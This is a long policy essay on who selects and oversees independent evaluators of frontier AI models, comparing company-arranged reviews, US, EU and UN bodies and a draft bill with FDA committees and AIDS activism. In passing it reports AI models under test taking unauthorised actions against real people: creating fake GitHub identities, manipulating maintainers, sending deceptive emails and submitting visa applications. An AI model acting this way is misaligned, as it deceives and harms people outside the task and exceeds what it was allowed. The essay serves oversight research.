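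The letter's signatories don't ask for anyone other than the companies to choose the evaluators. They also don't ask for users or people harmed by AI to take part. Their second condition resembles the fair balance of viewpoints that US law requires of federal committees, but all the viewpoints would come from organisations with "deep relevant technical expertise". They do describe embedded evaluation as a complement to wider oversight, not a replacement for it.

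### Control over publication

Anthropic's Amodei promised in September that evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. In private, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival.

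The talks covered two possible safeguards. Company employees might watch the evaluators as they worked, and people embedded at one company might have to stay away from the others. The second safeguard is reasonable for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would prevent an evaluator from comparing companies, which is one of the most useful things an outsider can do. METR later agreed to work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies cannot have imposed the broader version on it.

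OpenAI's rule that Apollo must report some conversations in advance would discourage employees from speaking frankly, and an observer in the room would do more damage. In its letter, the forum asks for private conversations instead.

Reuters also spoke to a person with experience of earlier dealings with the companies, who said that the secrets a company wants to protect can be the same facts an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, a new training method might explain both why a model is improving so fast and why it has become harder to monitor. The evaluator would want to describe the method and the company would want to hide it from competitors, without either acting in bad faith.

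Anthropic's terms for METR have varied, and so has its use of them.

| METR's work | What Anthropic could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, 20 October 2026 | Veto publication or redact any part | No redactions; METR made minor changes after comments from Anthropic |
| Review of the automated research section of the same report, 5 November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions |
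| Assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, 5 November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had the most power over the October review and made no redactions. This is probably weak evidence of restraint, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and had few secrets to reveal. They expected different terms for later work. As evaluators gain deeper access, their reports will rely more on evidence that readers cannot check.

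### METR's redacted report

METR's November assessment involved far more work than the earlier pre-release reviews. Bot Mutiny reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

To measure how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test results into a single score. Since October 2025 the score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

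METR's estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. At 1.3, Anthropic would make about 16 months of its former progress in a year, and at 3 it would make three years' worth. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier progress had been understated or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

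Readers cannot see much of the evidence they would need to choose between these figures. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Safety is a plausible reason to remove such information, since a faster race could be more dangerous, but a company would also want to remove it for purely commercial reasons. Nobody outside the arrangement can tell how much of the removed material needed protection.

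To give its readers some protection, METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic did not change METR's main conclusions, so it kept Amodei's promise in a narrow sense. But METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other researchers cannot check whether METR interpreted it correctly.

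The FDA also withholds trade secrets from the public, but its own reviewers see the confidential data and can question the company about it before the agency decides. For AI, a second evaluator with the same access as the first could review the first one's redacted findings and tell the public whether the redactions were justified, without revealing what they contained.

### Losing access after a bad report

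An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not get access to the company's next model. Bak-Coleman lists this as a problem that AEF-1 cannot solve. He is right that disclosure would not help much, because people already know that METR would like to keep its access to Anthropic.

The best evidence against this worry is that Anthropic did not shut METR out after METR criticised it in May 2026. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the small sample and the wording of a staff survey on which Anthropic had relied, and thought the argument missed the possibility of a substantial acceleration in research. By August METR staff were working inside the company, and in November they were free to write that its models might already have crossed its early-warning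 threshold.

One case can't settle the matter. METR is the best-known evaluator in the field, and a smaller organisation might be less safe, because fewer people would notice its dismissal. Outsiders also seldom learn about criticism that an evaluator considered but left out, so a record of published complaints makes evaluators look bolder than they are.

The forum's condition on retaliation would help with lawsuits and funding, but a company can still let an agreement expire. A fixed term of several years would be better, especially if the company could end it early only for a stated reason such as a breach of confidentiality. Temporary FDA committee members don't have this security either. The FDA can decline to invite a patient representative back, but the agency makes that decision, not the sponsor whose drug the patient criticised.

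### Paying reviewers at arm's length

Evelyn Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will create meaningful oversight. She has been a member of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about which posts to remove from Facebook and Instagram. The Board was an earlier attempt to make a technology company pay for independent criticism of itself.

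Meta, then called Facebook, committed $130 million to an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. The trust pays the Board's members and staff, so Meta can't take the money back or stop their pay over an unwelcome ruling. Meta must also follow the Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law.

The trust protects the members' pay, but Meta appointed the original trustees, chose the Board's first co-chairs and decides whether to add more money when the fund runs low. Meta can also reject the Board's recommendations on general policy, and the trust gives the Board no power to make Meta consult it. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hate speech, and the Board later complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily.

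A trust would give AI evaluators less independence than it gives the Oversight Board. Board members can read a disputed post for themselves, but an evaluator needs the company's permission to examine an unreleased model. An AI company could fund METR's work ten years in advance and still make it useless by refusing access. A trust for AI review would therefore need a contract guaranteeing access for the same period.

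Other proposals would spread the cost over the whole industry. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests that leading companies pay into a common fund started by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. An evaluator could then offend one company without losing its income. But evaluators might still hesitate to criticise practices all the companies share, particularly if the industry body ran the fund. The Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes outside assessments as something its members arrange "where appropriate", which leaves them a lot of discretion.

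The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. If the clearinghouse also assigned an evaluator to each company, companies would no longer choose their own. Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled or government funding.

Drug companies already pay for their own reviews in a similar way. US law makes them pay a large fee when they apply for a drug's approval, and the FDA uses these fees to fund much of its review work. Critics worry that this makes the agency too friendly to the industry. But a company that dislikes its reviewers can't pay less or choose different ones.

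*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026), whose lead author is a former OpenAI policy researcher, proposes a system closer to financial auditing. Independent auditors would use confidential information to check whether a company's safety claims were true and whether its practices met recognised standards. The paper sets out four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. It points out that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food.

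Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, so the proposal would not by itself make AI reviewers independent. After Enron collapsed, Congress put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring auditors, restricted moves from audit firms into senior jobs with their clients, and created a public body to inspect the auditors. An AI company could adopt part of this now. At OpenAI, for example, the Safety and Security Committee could hire the assessors and decide whether to renew their contracts, rather than leaving those decisions to the managers whose work the assessors examine.

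FDA committees and AI reviewers differ most in how their members are selected. An AI company could pay into a trust, accept a longer look-back period for reviewers' past jobs and allow fuller publication, and still avoid harsh reviews by choosing lenient reviewers.

| | FDA advisory committees | Outside AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects | The FDA for most seats; consumer and industry organisations have a say in theirs; the sponsor has none | The company under review |
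| Who pays | The government, partly from fees that drug companies must pay whatever the outcome | Varies: Anthropic pays Accenture, but gave METR only free tokens for its November assessment |
| Past and future jobs | Checks cover current ties, job negotiations and some work in the past year | AEF-1's checklist asks about simultaneous jobs; other ties fall under a general duty to disclose |
| Control over publication | The FDA must release transcripts and papers, apart from trade secrets and other protected material | Anthropic can redact non-public information from METR's reports; METR can say when this affects its findings |
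| Risk after a bad report | The sponsor cannot remove a member, but the FDA can choose not to invite or reappoint one | The company can decline to renew access, although Anthropic gave METR more after criticism in May 2026 |

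## Who sits on the public bodies that review AI models

If governments chose the reviewers, AI companies could no longer pick lenient ones. In 2026 the US government set up its own review of some advanced models before release, but it staffed the review with officials and told only a few companies the rules. The European Union and the United Nations have each provided for a panel of scientists. The EU also has an advisory forum, which is the only one of these bodies that reserves places for civil society (organisations outside government and business, such as consumer groups), but the forum cannot start an investigation.

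| Body | Who chooses the members | Place for civil society | What it can see | What it can trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US review before release | The administration, from its own officials | None announced | Models that developers volunteer, for up to 30 days | Nothing binding |
| US Super Intelligence Force | The administration | None among its leaders | Incidents that companies report | Voluntary deadlines |
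| Licensed auditors in a draft US bill | The company, from a list that a federal centre has licensed | None reserved | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Referral to the Attorney General |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | None, since all members are independent experts | Company information that the Commission requests for it | An alert that may lead to an investigation |
| EU advisory forum | The Commission, apart from five permanent members | Yes | No right to company information | Nothing, although it can give opinions on request |
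| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | None reserved | No right to company information | Nothing, although it reports every year |

### The US executive order

President Trump ordered the US review on 2 June 2026. The Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several departments 60 days to design it. The order concerns "covered frontier models", which are models with advanced abilities in cyber attack and defence. It sets out four steps:

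1. Agencies develop classified tests of what a model can do in cybersecurity.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to be covered.
3. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to protect critical infrastructure.

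An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The 30-day maximum is still longer than any company-arranged review whose length has been published, but a developer can offer less time or none.

The order names only federal officials as decision-makers, so FACA does not require the government to balance the membership or open the meetings. The order also calls for some users of AI, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, to have access to covered models where appropriate. They would use the models to defend their own computers, but would not advise on whether a model should go on sale.

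The review tests hacking ability, which also limits who could claim a seat, as people harmed by chatbots have little to contribute to such a test. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris Lehane of OpenAI welcomed the order but said safety frameworks should draw on "technical expertise and broad stakeholder input". The order provides for technical expertise but not for input from a broad range of stakeholders.

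The order rules out a compulsory licence for new models, and under its final section nobody can use it to enforce a right against the government. A consumer group therefore couldn't use it to demand the test results or to make officials examine a model they had ignored.

### Releases in summer 2026

Federal staff were already testing models when Trump signed the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had announced voluntary early-access agreements with several leading developers on 5 May, according to the consultancy EY.

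By July, journalists were asking how the government had reached its view on two new models, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable. CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI's frontier model was safe to release?* (2026), a notice from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a TechCrunch article on the lack of transparency in how officials evaluate and approve such releases. "Approve" is an awkward word here because the order disclaims any power to license. But a company might still hesitate to release a model if the NSA objected, even if the company had volunteered for the review.

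Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline. Semafor reported that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen it on 4 August, the day the White House called them in to discuss it. They agreed to the arrangement at that meeting, but the administration did not plan to publish it.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the best account of the framework's contents. The framework reportedly covers models that are closed-source, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined the last two terms. Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready to launch. A mix of administration officials, rather than a single agency, would run the review. They would keep the model in a high-security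 environment, log access to it and limit its use by the company's employees.

That last condition would temporarily reduce the risk from internal use that worried Apollo Research, if companies followed it, but it would come too late to prevent harm earlier in development. The framework also appears not to cover models whose weights anyone can download at all, including the Chinese models that most worry US policymakers.

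Government testing can also endanger outsiders. Nolan reports that in July two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests at Britain's AI Security Institute. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, tried to manipulate the people who maintain software there, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards.

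The programmers the models targeted had not agreed to take part in an experiment. In drug research, an ethics committee must approve a trial before it starts, and FDA rules require that committee to include someone whose main concerns are not scientific. A public body that tests AI on the open internet could reasonably adopt the same rule. The rule would give affected people a say in how the government tests a model, which is a separate question from whether the company should release it.

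### The campaign to publish the framework

Critics of the secrecy held differing political views. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, wanted a civilian agency to oversee AI so that the public could see and question its work. Nolan reports that smaller developers feared customers would prefer models that appeared to have government approval.

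On 9 September, 28 organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology wrote to Trump asking for the framework's release (ARI, 2026). The signatories included Public Citizen, the Consumer Federation of America and the National Consumers League, the kind of organisations that could vote for a consumer representative at the FDA. A disability group, a fair housing alliance, an association of voice actors and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity also signed.

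The letter asked for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that the government might have to withhold some passages for national security. It argued that Congress could not sensibly write AI laws without that information, and warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench their position.

The groups asked only to see the rules, not to sit on the body that applies them, see its findings or comment on a particular model. Publishing the rules would still help them, because it is hard to argue for a seat on a panel without knowing who is on it or what it decides. It is reasonable for the government to keep the exact tests secret, because a developer could train a model to pass them. That reason doesn't apply to the names of the offices that run the review or the procedure for settling a disagreement.

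### The White House accord

Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI.) The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the companies agreed to establish:

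- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They should also stop it from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

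Under the accord, the company chooses its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord creates no legal duties, although it mentions possible later laws or regulations. Anthropic's Dario Amodei described it as only "a start".

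Desai (2026), in *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, objects that the deal calls for independent assessments without defining independence, stating who is qualified to do them or explaining how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the same firm to design its controls and then audit them. It could also give an honest auditor such a narrow task that the report would miss the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and outside checks on the quality of each audit.

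Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in rules that favour accredited firms like hers. But her point about the definition is sound. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, published eleven days before the accord, contained a usable test of independence that the accord could have adopted in one sentence. Desai's proposals would not give the public a seat either, since her intended readers are boards, regulators and business customers.

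### The Super Intelligence Force

In October the administration set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. A State Department spokesman told Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, that the force's first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force formally adopted its charter in mid-October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

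The government department affected by the visa incident could easily get the attention of a government task force, but a small business whose website an AI agent had damaged would find it harder. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, with Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson as vice chairs. None of the four represents consumers or civil society.

In early December the force and the six companies agreed dates for the accord's commitments. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and should aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

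These commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and receive the report a year later without missing any of the dates. The force could also have defined independence when it agreed the timetable, but the published commitments still require only "an external auditor".

### The draft Great American AI Act

Two members of Congress, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, have proposed making such audits compulsory. Their *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would require large AI developers to hire an "independent verification organization". It is a discussion draft from 2 June, the same day as Trump's order, and has no bill number. By August Trahan was co-sponsoring a newer bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Nolan describes as putting AI oversight under civilian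 control. The earlier draft is still worth studying because it deals in detail with most of the weaknesses in today's voluntary reviews.

The draft covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. CAISI's director, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, would license the auditors. The process would then run as follows:

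1. An organisation applies for a licence with a plan of its methods. It must report its funding and show that it is independent of the AI industry.
2. Each large developer hires a licensed auditor within a year of the law's passage and has an audit twice a year.
3. The developer gives the auditor the unredacted records, staff and systems that it reasonably needs. It can impose narrow limits to protect secrets, and the auditor must report any limit that matters.
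4. The auditor sends CAISI a report with any corrections it recommends.
5. Within 30 days of the audit, the developer tells CAISI what it will do, and attaches the auditor's signed opinion on whether that is enough.

If the auditor decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to tell CAISI, and the developer then has seven days to respond. If a developer's breach of the audit rules poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor must refer the matter to the Attorney General. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the reports and referrals.

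This would give auditors much better access than OpenAI has given its embedded assessors, and the developer could not ignore them without saying so. It could more easily reject a correction they recommended. The draft sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, failing to hire an auditor, or hiding or misstating information, but it does not list rejecting a correction as an offence. CAISI could still write regulations that make some corrections compulsory.

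The developer would also still choose its auditor. Licensing would exclude firms with obvious ties to the industry, but a developer could look for the most lenient licensed firm. CAISI could revoke the licence of an auditor whose approved models turned out to be unsafe, which should discourage extreme leniency. CAISI could remove the problem by assigning auditors itself, but the draft does not provide for this.

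Auditors would have to make a large value judgement about whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level. The draft defines the risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, taking account of the probability and size of each. For example, if a model will bring $20 billion of benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $10 billion, so the model would pass.

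The people who gain the $20 billion may be customers and shareholders, while the disaster could harm anyone. The definition doesn't account for who benefits, who bears the risk, or whether the people at risk would accept the trade-off. FDA committees include patients and consumers partly to answer questions like these. Under the draft, a private audit firm would answer them in a report that the public couldn't obtain, because audit reports would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. CAISI would publish only periodic summaries of the findings as a whole.

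"Catastrophic risk" is also defined narrowly, as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A chatbot that encouraged individual users to harm themselves would fall outside this definition, and groups concerned with such harms would have to rely on other laws.

Under the draft, anyone could send CAISI a confidential report of a critical safety incident. CAISI would have to review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public. Officials writing the regulations would have to consult stakeholders "including" academia, the open-source community, and private and public sector entities. The list doesn't mention consumer groups or people harmed by AI, though officials could still consult them.

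Public representatives may have a better chance of joining the expert panels that would advise CAISI on granting and revoking auditors' licences. The draft doesn't specify who should sit on these panels. If they included people from outside the federal government, FACA would probably apply and require a fair balance of viewpoints. A consumer organisation might then argue for a seat, where it could question an auditor's independence before the auditor began auditing companies.

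The audit rules would expire three years after the law's passage unless Congress renewed them. The first audits would be due after a year and others every six months, so developers would go through only four or five rounds. For the same three years, the draft would stop states from regulating the development of AI models. Victims of a catastrophe would also find it hard to sue a licensed auditor, since they would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Protecting auditors from ruinous lawsuits may be necessary to get any firm to do the work, but it weakens one of the few forms of recourse outsiders would have.

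### The European Union's panel and forum

The EU's AI Act puts experts and representatives on separate bodies. Article 68 sets up a scientific panel of experts, whom the European Commission selects for their up-to-date knowledge of AI. They must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. The Commission must also ensure fair representation of women and men and of different countries. Its 2025 call for applications sought 60 experts for renewable two-year terms.

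Each expert must publicly declare their interests, whereas the FDA keeps its members' forms confidential. A European consumer group could therefore check an expert's declaration against other public records.

Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It can do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons. The Commission may then demand documents from the company or evaluate the model, and it can appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation.

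The panel can therefore issue an alert without being asked, which an FDA committee can't do. It can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a company when the panel needs it for its work. In both cases the Commission decides whether to act. An alert would still be awkward to ignore, because the Commission must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before using its powers in response.

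Article 67 of the EU AI Act sets up an advisory forum that includes industry, start-ups, smaller businesses, academia and civil society. The Commission appoints its members for two years from stakeholders with recognised expertise in AI, and must balance commercial with non-commercial interests. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do three organisations that write technical standards.

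This duty of balance is more specific than FACA's. A forum with ten technology companies and one consumer group would break it. But a seat gives civil society little power, because the forum prepares its opinions at the request of the Commission or the AI Board, cannot issue a qualified alert, and has no right to see a company's evidence.

In Britain, NICE's lay members help decide on every treatment, but the EU's forum does not have to consider any particular model. A civil society member who learned of a dangerous model would do best to persuade someone on the scientific panel, which can issue alerts. The Commission could give the forum a larger role by asking it whether the risk is acceptable whenever the panel issues an alert.

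Article 85 lets anyone who believes a company has broken the Act complain to a national authority. For general-purpose models, Article 89 gives a specific right to complain only to "downstream providers", the businesses that build products on those models. A company that uses a model in its app therefore has a clearer way to complain to the AI Office than someone the app has harmed.

### The United Nations panel

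The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. General Assembly resolution 79/325, adopted in August 2025, set out how to choose them. After an open call for candidates, the Secretary-General recommended a list based on expertise and a balance of regions and sexes. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, with the United States voting against.

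The resolution allows at most two panel members of the same nationality or from the same institution, and excludes UN employees. These rules don't reserve places for consumers, workers or people harmed by AI, although such a person could qualify as an expert. The panel summarises research in an annual report meant to inform policy without prescribing it. It can't inspect an unreleased model or oblige a company to answer questions.

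In September 2026 an investigation by the British newspaper Byline Times found that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it had assessed. The donors had funded OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, according to Ahmed's *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (2026).

These ties are more remote than a job or shares at an AI company, and resemble the links Bak-Coleman traced among private evaluators. The resolution requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, but a scientist may not consider a research grant a tie to an AI company just because the donor also invested in one. The UN could ask members who has funded their work and whether those funders have stakes in AI companies.

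The panel has no power over any company and depends entirely on governments trusting its reports, so even an indirect tie could lose it most of its influence. By contrast, an auditor with a legal right to enter a company would still be of some use to a sceptical public, because it could find documents that others could check.

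## How accountability groups could gain comparable standing

The EU's advisory forum is the only public body set up to review AI that reserves places for civil society. Patients had no places on FDA committees until the 1990s. People with AIDS won theirs by learning the science, using their influence over who joined drug trials and protesting in public, and the officials they faced had the power to grant them places. AI accountability groups have some technical skill and public sympathy, but they control nothing that AI companies need as badly as researchers needed trial volunteers. Companies also don't need a US agency's approval to release a model, so there is no regular decision for these groups to advise on.

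### How people with AIDS won their seats

People with AIDS asked for representation almost as soon as they organised. *The Denver Principles* (1983), written by the Advisory Committee of People with AIDS, urged others with the disease to choose their own representatives, take part "at every level of decision-making" and sit on the boards of the organisations that looked after them.

The campaign reached the FDA five years later, as the sociologist Steven Epstein describes in his history of AIDS activism, *Impure Science* (1996). On 11 October 1988 more than a thousand demonstrators gathered at the agency's headquarters in Maryland to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Some lay on the ground holding mock tombstones, and police arrested 200 people. The New York chapter of ACT UP, the protest network behind much of the campaign, had written a 35-page handbook on how the FDA approved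 drugs and what the agency should change. When activists met FDA officials two weeks later, they raised a handful of priorities instead of listing every demand.

The activists then turned to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which paid for most government trials of AIDS drugs. Researchers on its committees decided in closed meetings which drugs to test. In late 1989 the institute offered activists an advisory group that would meet the researchers four times a year. The activists wanted seats on the committees themselves, and in May 1990 a thousand people demonstrated on the campus of the National Institutes of Health, the institute's parent agency. Anthony Fauci, the institute's director, eventually opened all the meetings and gave each of the advisory group's 22 members a regular committee seat.

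Progress at the FDA was slower. Hudson Valley Press' *The AIDS Crisis and FDA, 30 Years Later* describes jet-lagged activists from San Francisco speaking at a public hearing at 8:30 in the morning, before the company and the FDA had presented any data. They had not seen the papers either. The FDA has published different dates for when it first seated a patient representative, 1991 in one timeline and 1993 in *Learn more about Patient Engagement*.

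Patient representatives could not vote at first. Eleven served on committees reviewing cancer-related products between February 1995 and December 1996, according to an archived FDA page. On 13 December 1996, thirteen years after the Denver statement, the agency announced that patient representatives would have full voting rights. That promise was broader than the agency's current rule, which requires technical expertise.

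### Learning the science

Few of the leading activists were scientists. Mark Harrington, who led much of ACT UP's work on treatments, had studied German critical theory and written film scripts. He stayed up one night listing the words he didn't understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Epstein found that researchers took activists seriously once they could discuss a trial in the researchers' own terms.

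The activists also found allies in an existing scientific dispute over who should be admitted to trials. Many researchers wanted to include only patients with similar test results who took no other drugs. Jim Eigo of ACT UP pointed out that one New York site had screened 150 people with AIDS for a trial and found three eligible. Several government statisticians already thought such rules were needlessly strict, and one of them, Susan Ellenberg, invited activists to join her working group. In October 1990 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a paper in which statisticians and an AIDS researcher argued for broader entry rules.

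AI accountability groups could do something similar. Evaluators already want longer reviews and private conversations with company staff, and a consumer group that understood why could support them in public. The groups themselves are likely to know most about how AI harms people in ordinary use. A charity that supports bereaved families may know more than an AI company about how a vulnerable teenager talks to a chatbot, though it will probably know much less about whether a model can deceive its developers.

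AIDS activists met the same limit. When Harrington and his colleague Gregg Gonsalves began to review basic research in 1992, they acknowledged that activists' expertise in clinical trials came from lived experience, which gave most of them no such expertise in laboratory science. A reasonable answer to the objection that accountability groups lack expertise is that they should have the strongest voice on questions where their experience helps and rely on independent assessors for the rest.

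Learning the science changed the activists too. Eigo had opposed all trials in which some patients received a placebo, but came to accept short ones that answered an important question. The activists who had learned the science also grew apart from the others. Women in ACT UP's New York chapter had to stage a sit-in to get a meeting with officials whom the men on its treatment committee saw routinely. Some of the women proposed a six-month halt to such meetings, and the core of the treatment committee left to form a separate group. A seat on an AI panel could divide an accountability group in the same way, because members who read the confidential papers can't share them with the rest of the group.

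### Control over trials

Researchers needed people with AIDS to test AIDS drugs. Many patients who joined a trial only to get a drug were secretly taking other medicines, sharing pills or dropping out when they learned they were on a placebo. Martin Delaney, who ran a treatment information group in San Francisco, told researchers in 1988 that these practices would soon make valid trials impossible. He argued that patients who could get the drugs elsewhere would make better volunteers. Anthony Fauci accepted the argument in 1989 and backed a scheme to supply experimental drugs outside trials.

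AI companies don't depend on any organised group of volunteers in this way. They can test a model with paid contractors and their own staff, and a user who leaves in protest is one among millions. Accountability groups can collect reports of harm that companies might want to see, but the companies already have records of what their chatbots said.

Business customers have more leverage. *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI* (Mills, 2026) reported that JPMorgan, GM, Pfizer and other companies wanted a bigger say in AI policy because they use the technology. They can fairly claim to speak as users, but not for the people they use it on. If Congress created a single seat for "users" of AI, a bank could fill it and end up representing its own customers.

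Public bodies also buy AI, and accountability groups can lobby them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments include audits in their purchasing rules, especially for health and defence. A health service could go further and refuse to buy a model unless a panel with patient members had reviewed it. This would give the groups some of the bargaining power that AIDS activists got from clinical trials, though only over companies that wanted the contract.

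### Public pressure and a decision-maker

Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a poll in which 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. But someone who wants safety standards hasn't necessarily chosen Public Citizen or anyone else to represent them. Many AIDS activists were fighting for their own or their friends' lives, which made them far more persistent than most people who tell a pollster they want more regulation.

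AIDS activists also had some powerful allies because they wanted the FDA to move faster. The *Wall Street Journal* and the Heritage Foundation had long argued for weaker drug regulation, while consumer groups tended to oppose it. AI accountability groups mostly want companies to take more care, which may mean moving more slowly. Companies would lose money if they agreed, and the Trump administration opposes a slowdown.

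The activists also had the advantage of asking for things an official could grant. Fauci could supply experimental drugs more widely without a new law and seat activists over the researchers' objections. US officials have some power over AI releases. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, reports that the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its public release, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. But the department acted against Fable 5 under an export-control directive, not through a regular review on which outsiders could advise. The administration could now invite a consumer representative to join its voluntary review, but that review gives officials no power to refuse a release.

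On 16 September 2026, ARI (2026) and other accountability groups, including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to pass stronger laws. They did not ask for seats on whatever body would apply the standards. The groups that wrote to Trump a week earlier had not asked for seats either, only to see the rules.

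Accountability groups could ask for a decision-making body and a formal role in advising it at the same time. Seeking the body first makes sense, but the draft Great American AI Act shows the danger of waiting to ask for the role. It would create a system of audits without reserving a place for consumers or affected people. Once Congress has passed such a law, the groups might wait years for another chance to amend it.

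### Who would represent the people AI affects

Doctors could diagnose AIDS, so it was fairly clear who had it, but there is no comparable test for who is affected by AI. The people at risk include users, people whom companies assess with AI, and people who have never used a model, such as programmers whose websites an AI agent attacks. Their interests also differ. A small business may want a capable, unrestricted model, while fraud victims may want the company to restrict it.

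The official definition of AIDS drew largely on the infections that gay men developed, so women with other symptoms often didn't count as having it. They could miss out on disability benefits, and researchers seldom collected the evidence that might have widened the definition. A panel that chose members from the people harmed in recorded AI incidents would also leave out those who never learned that an AI system had harmed them.

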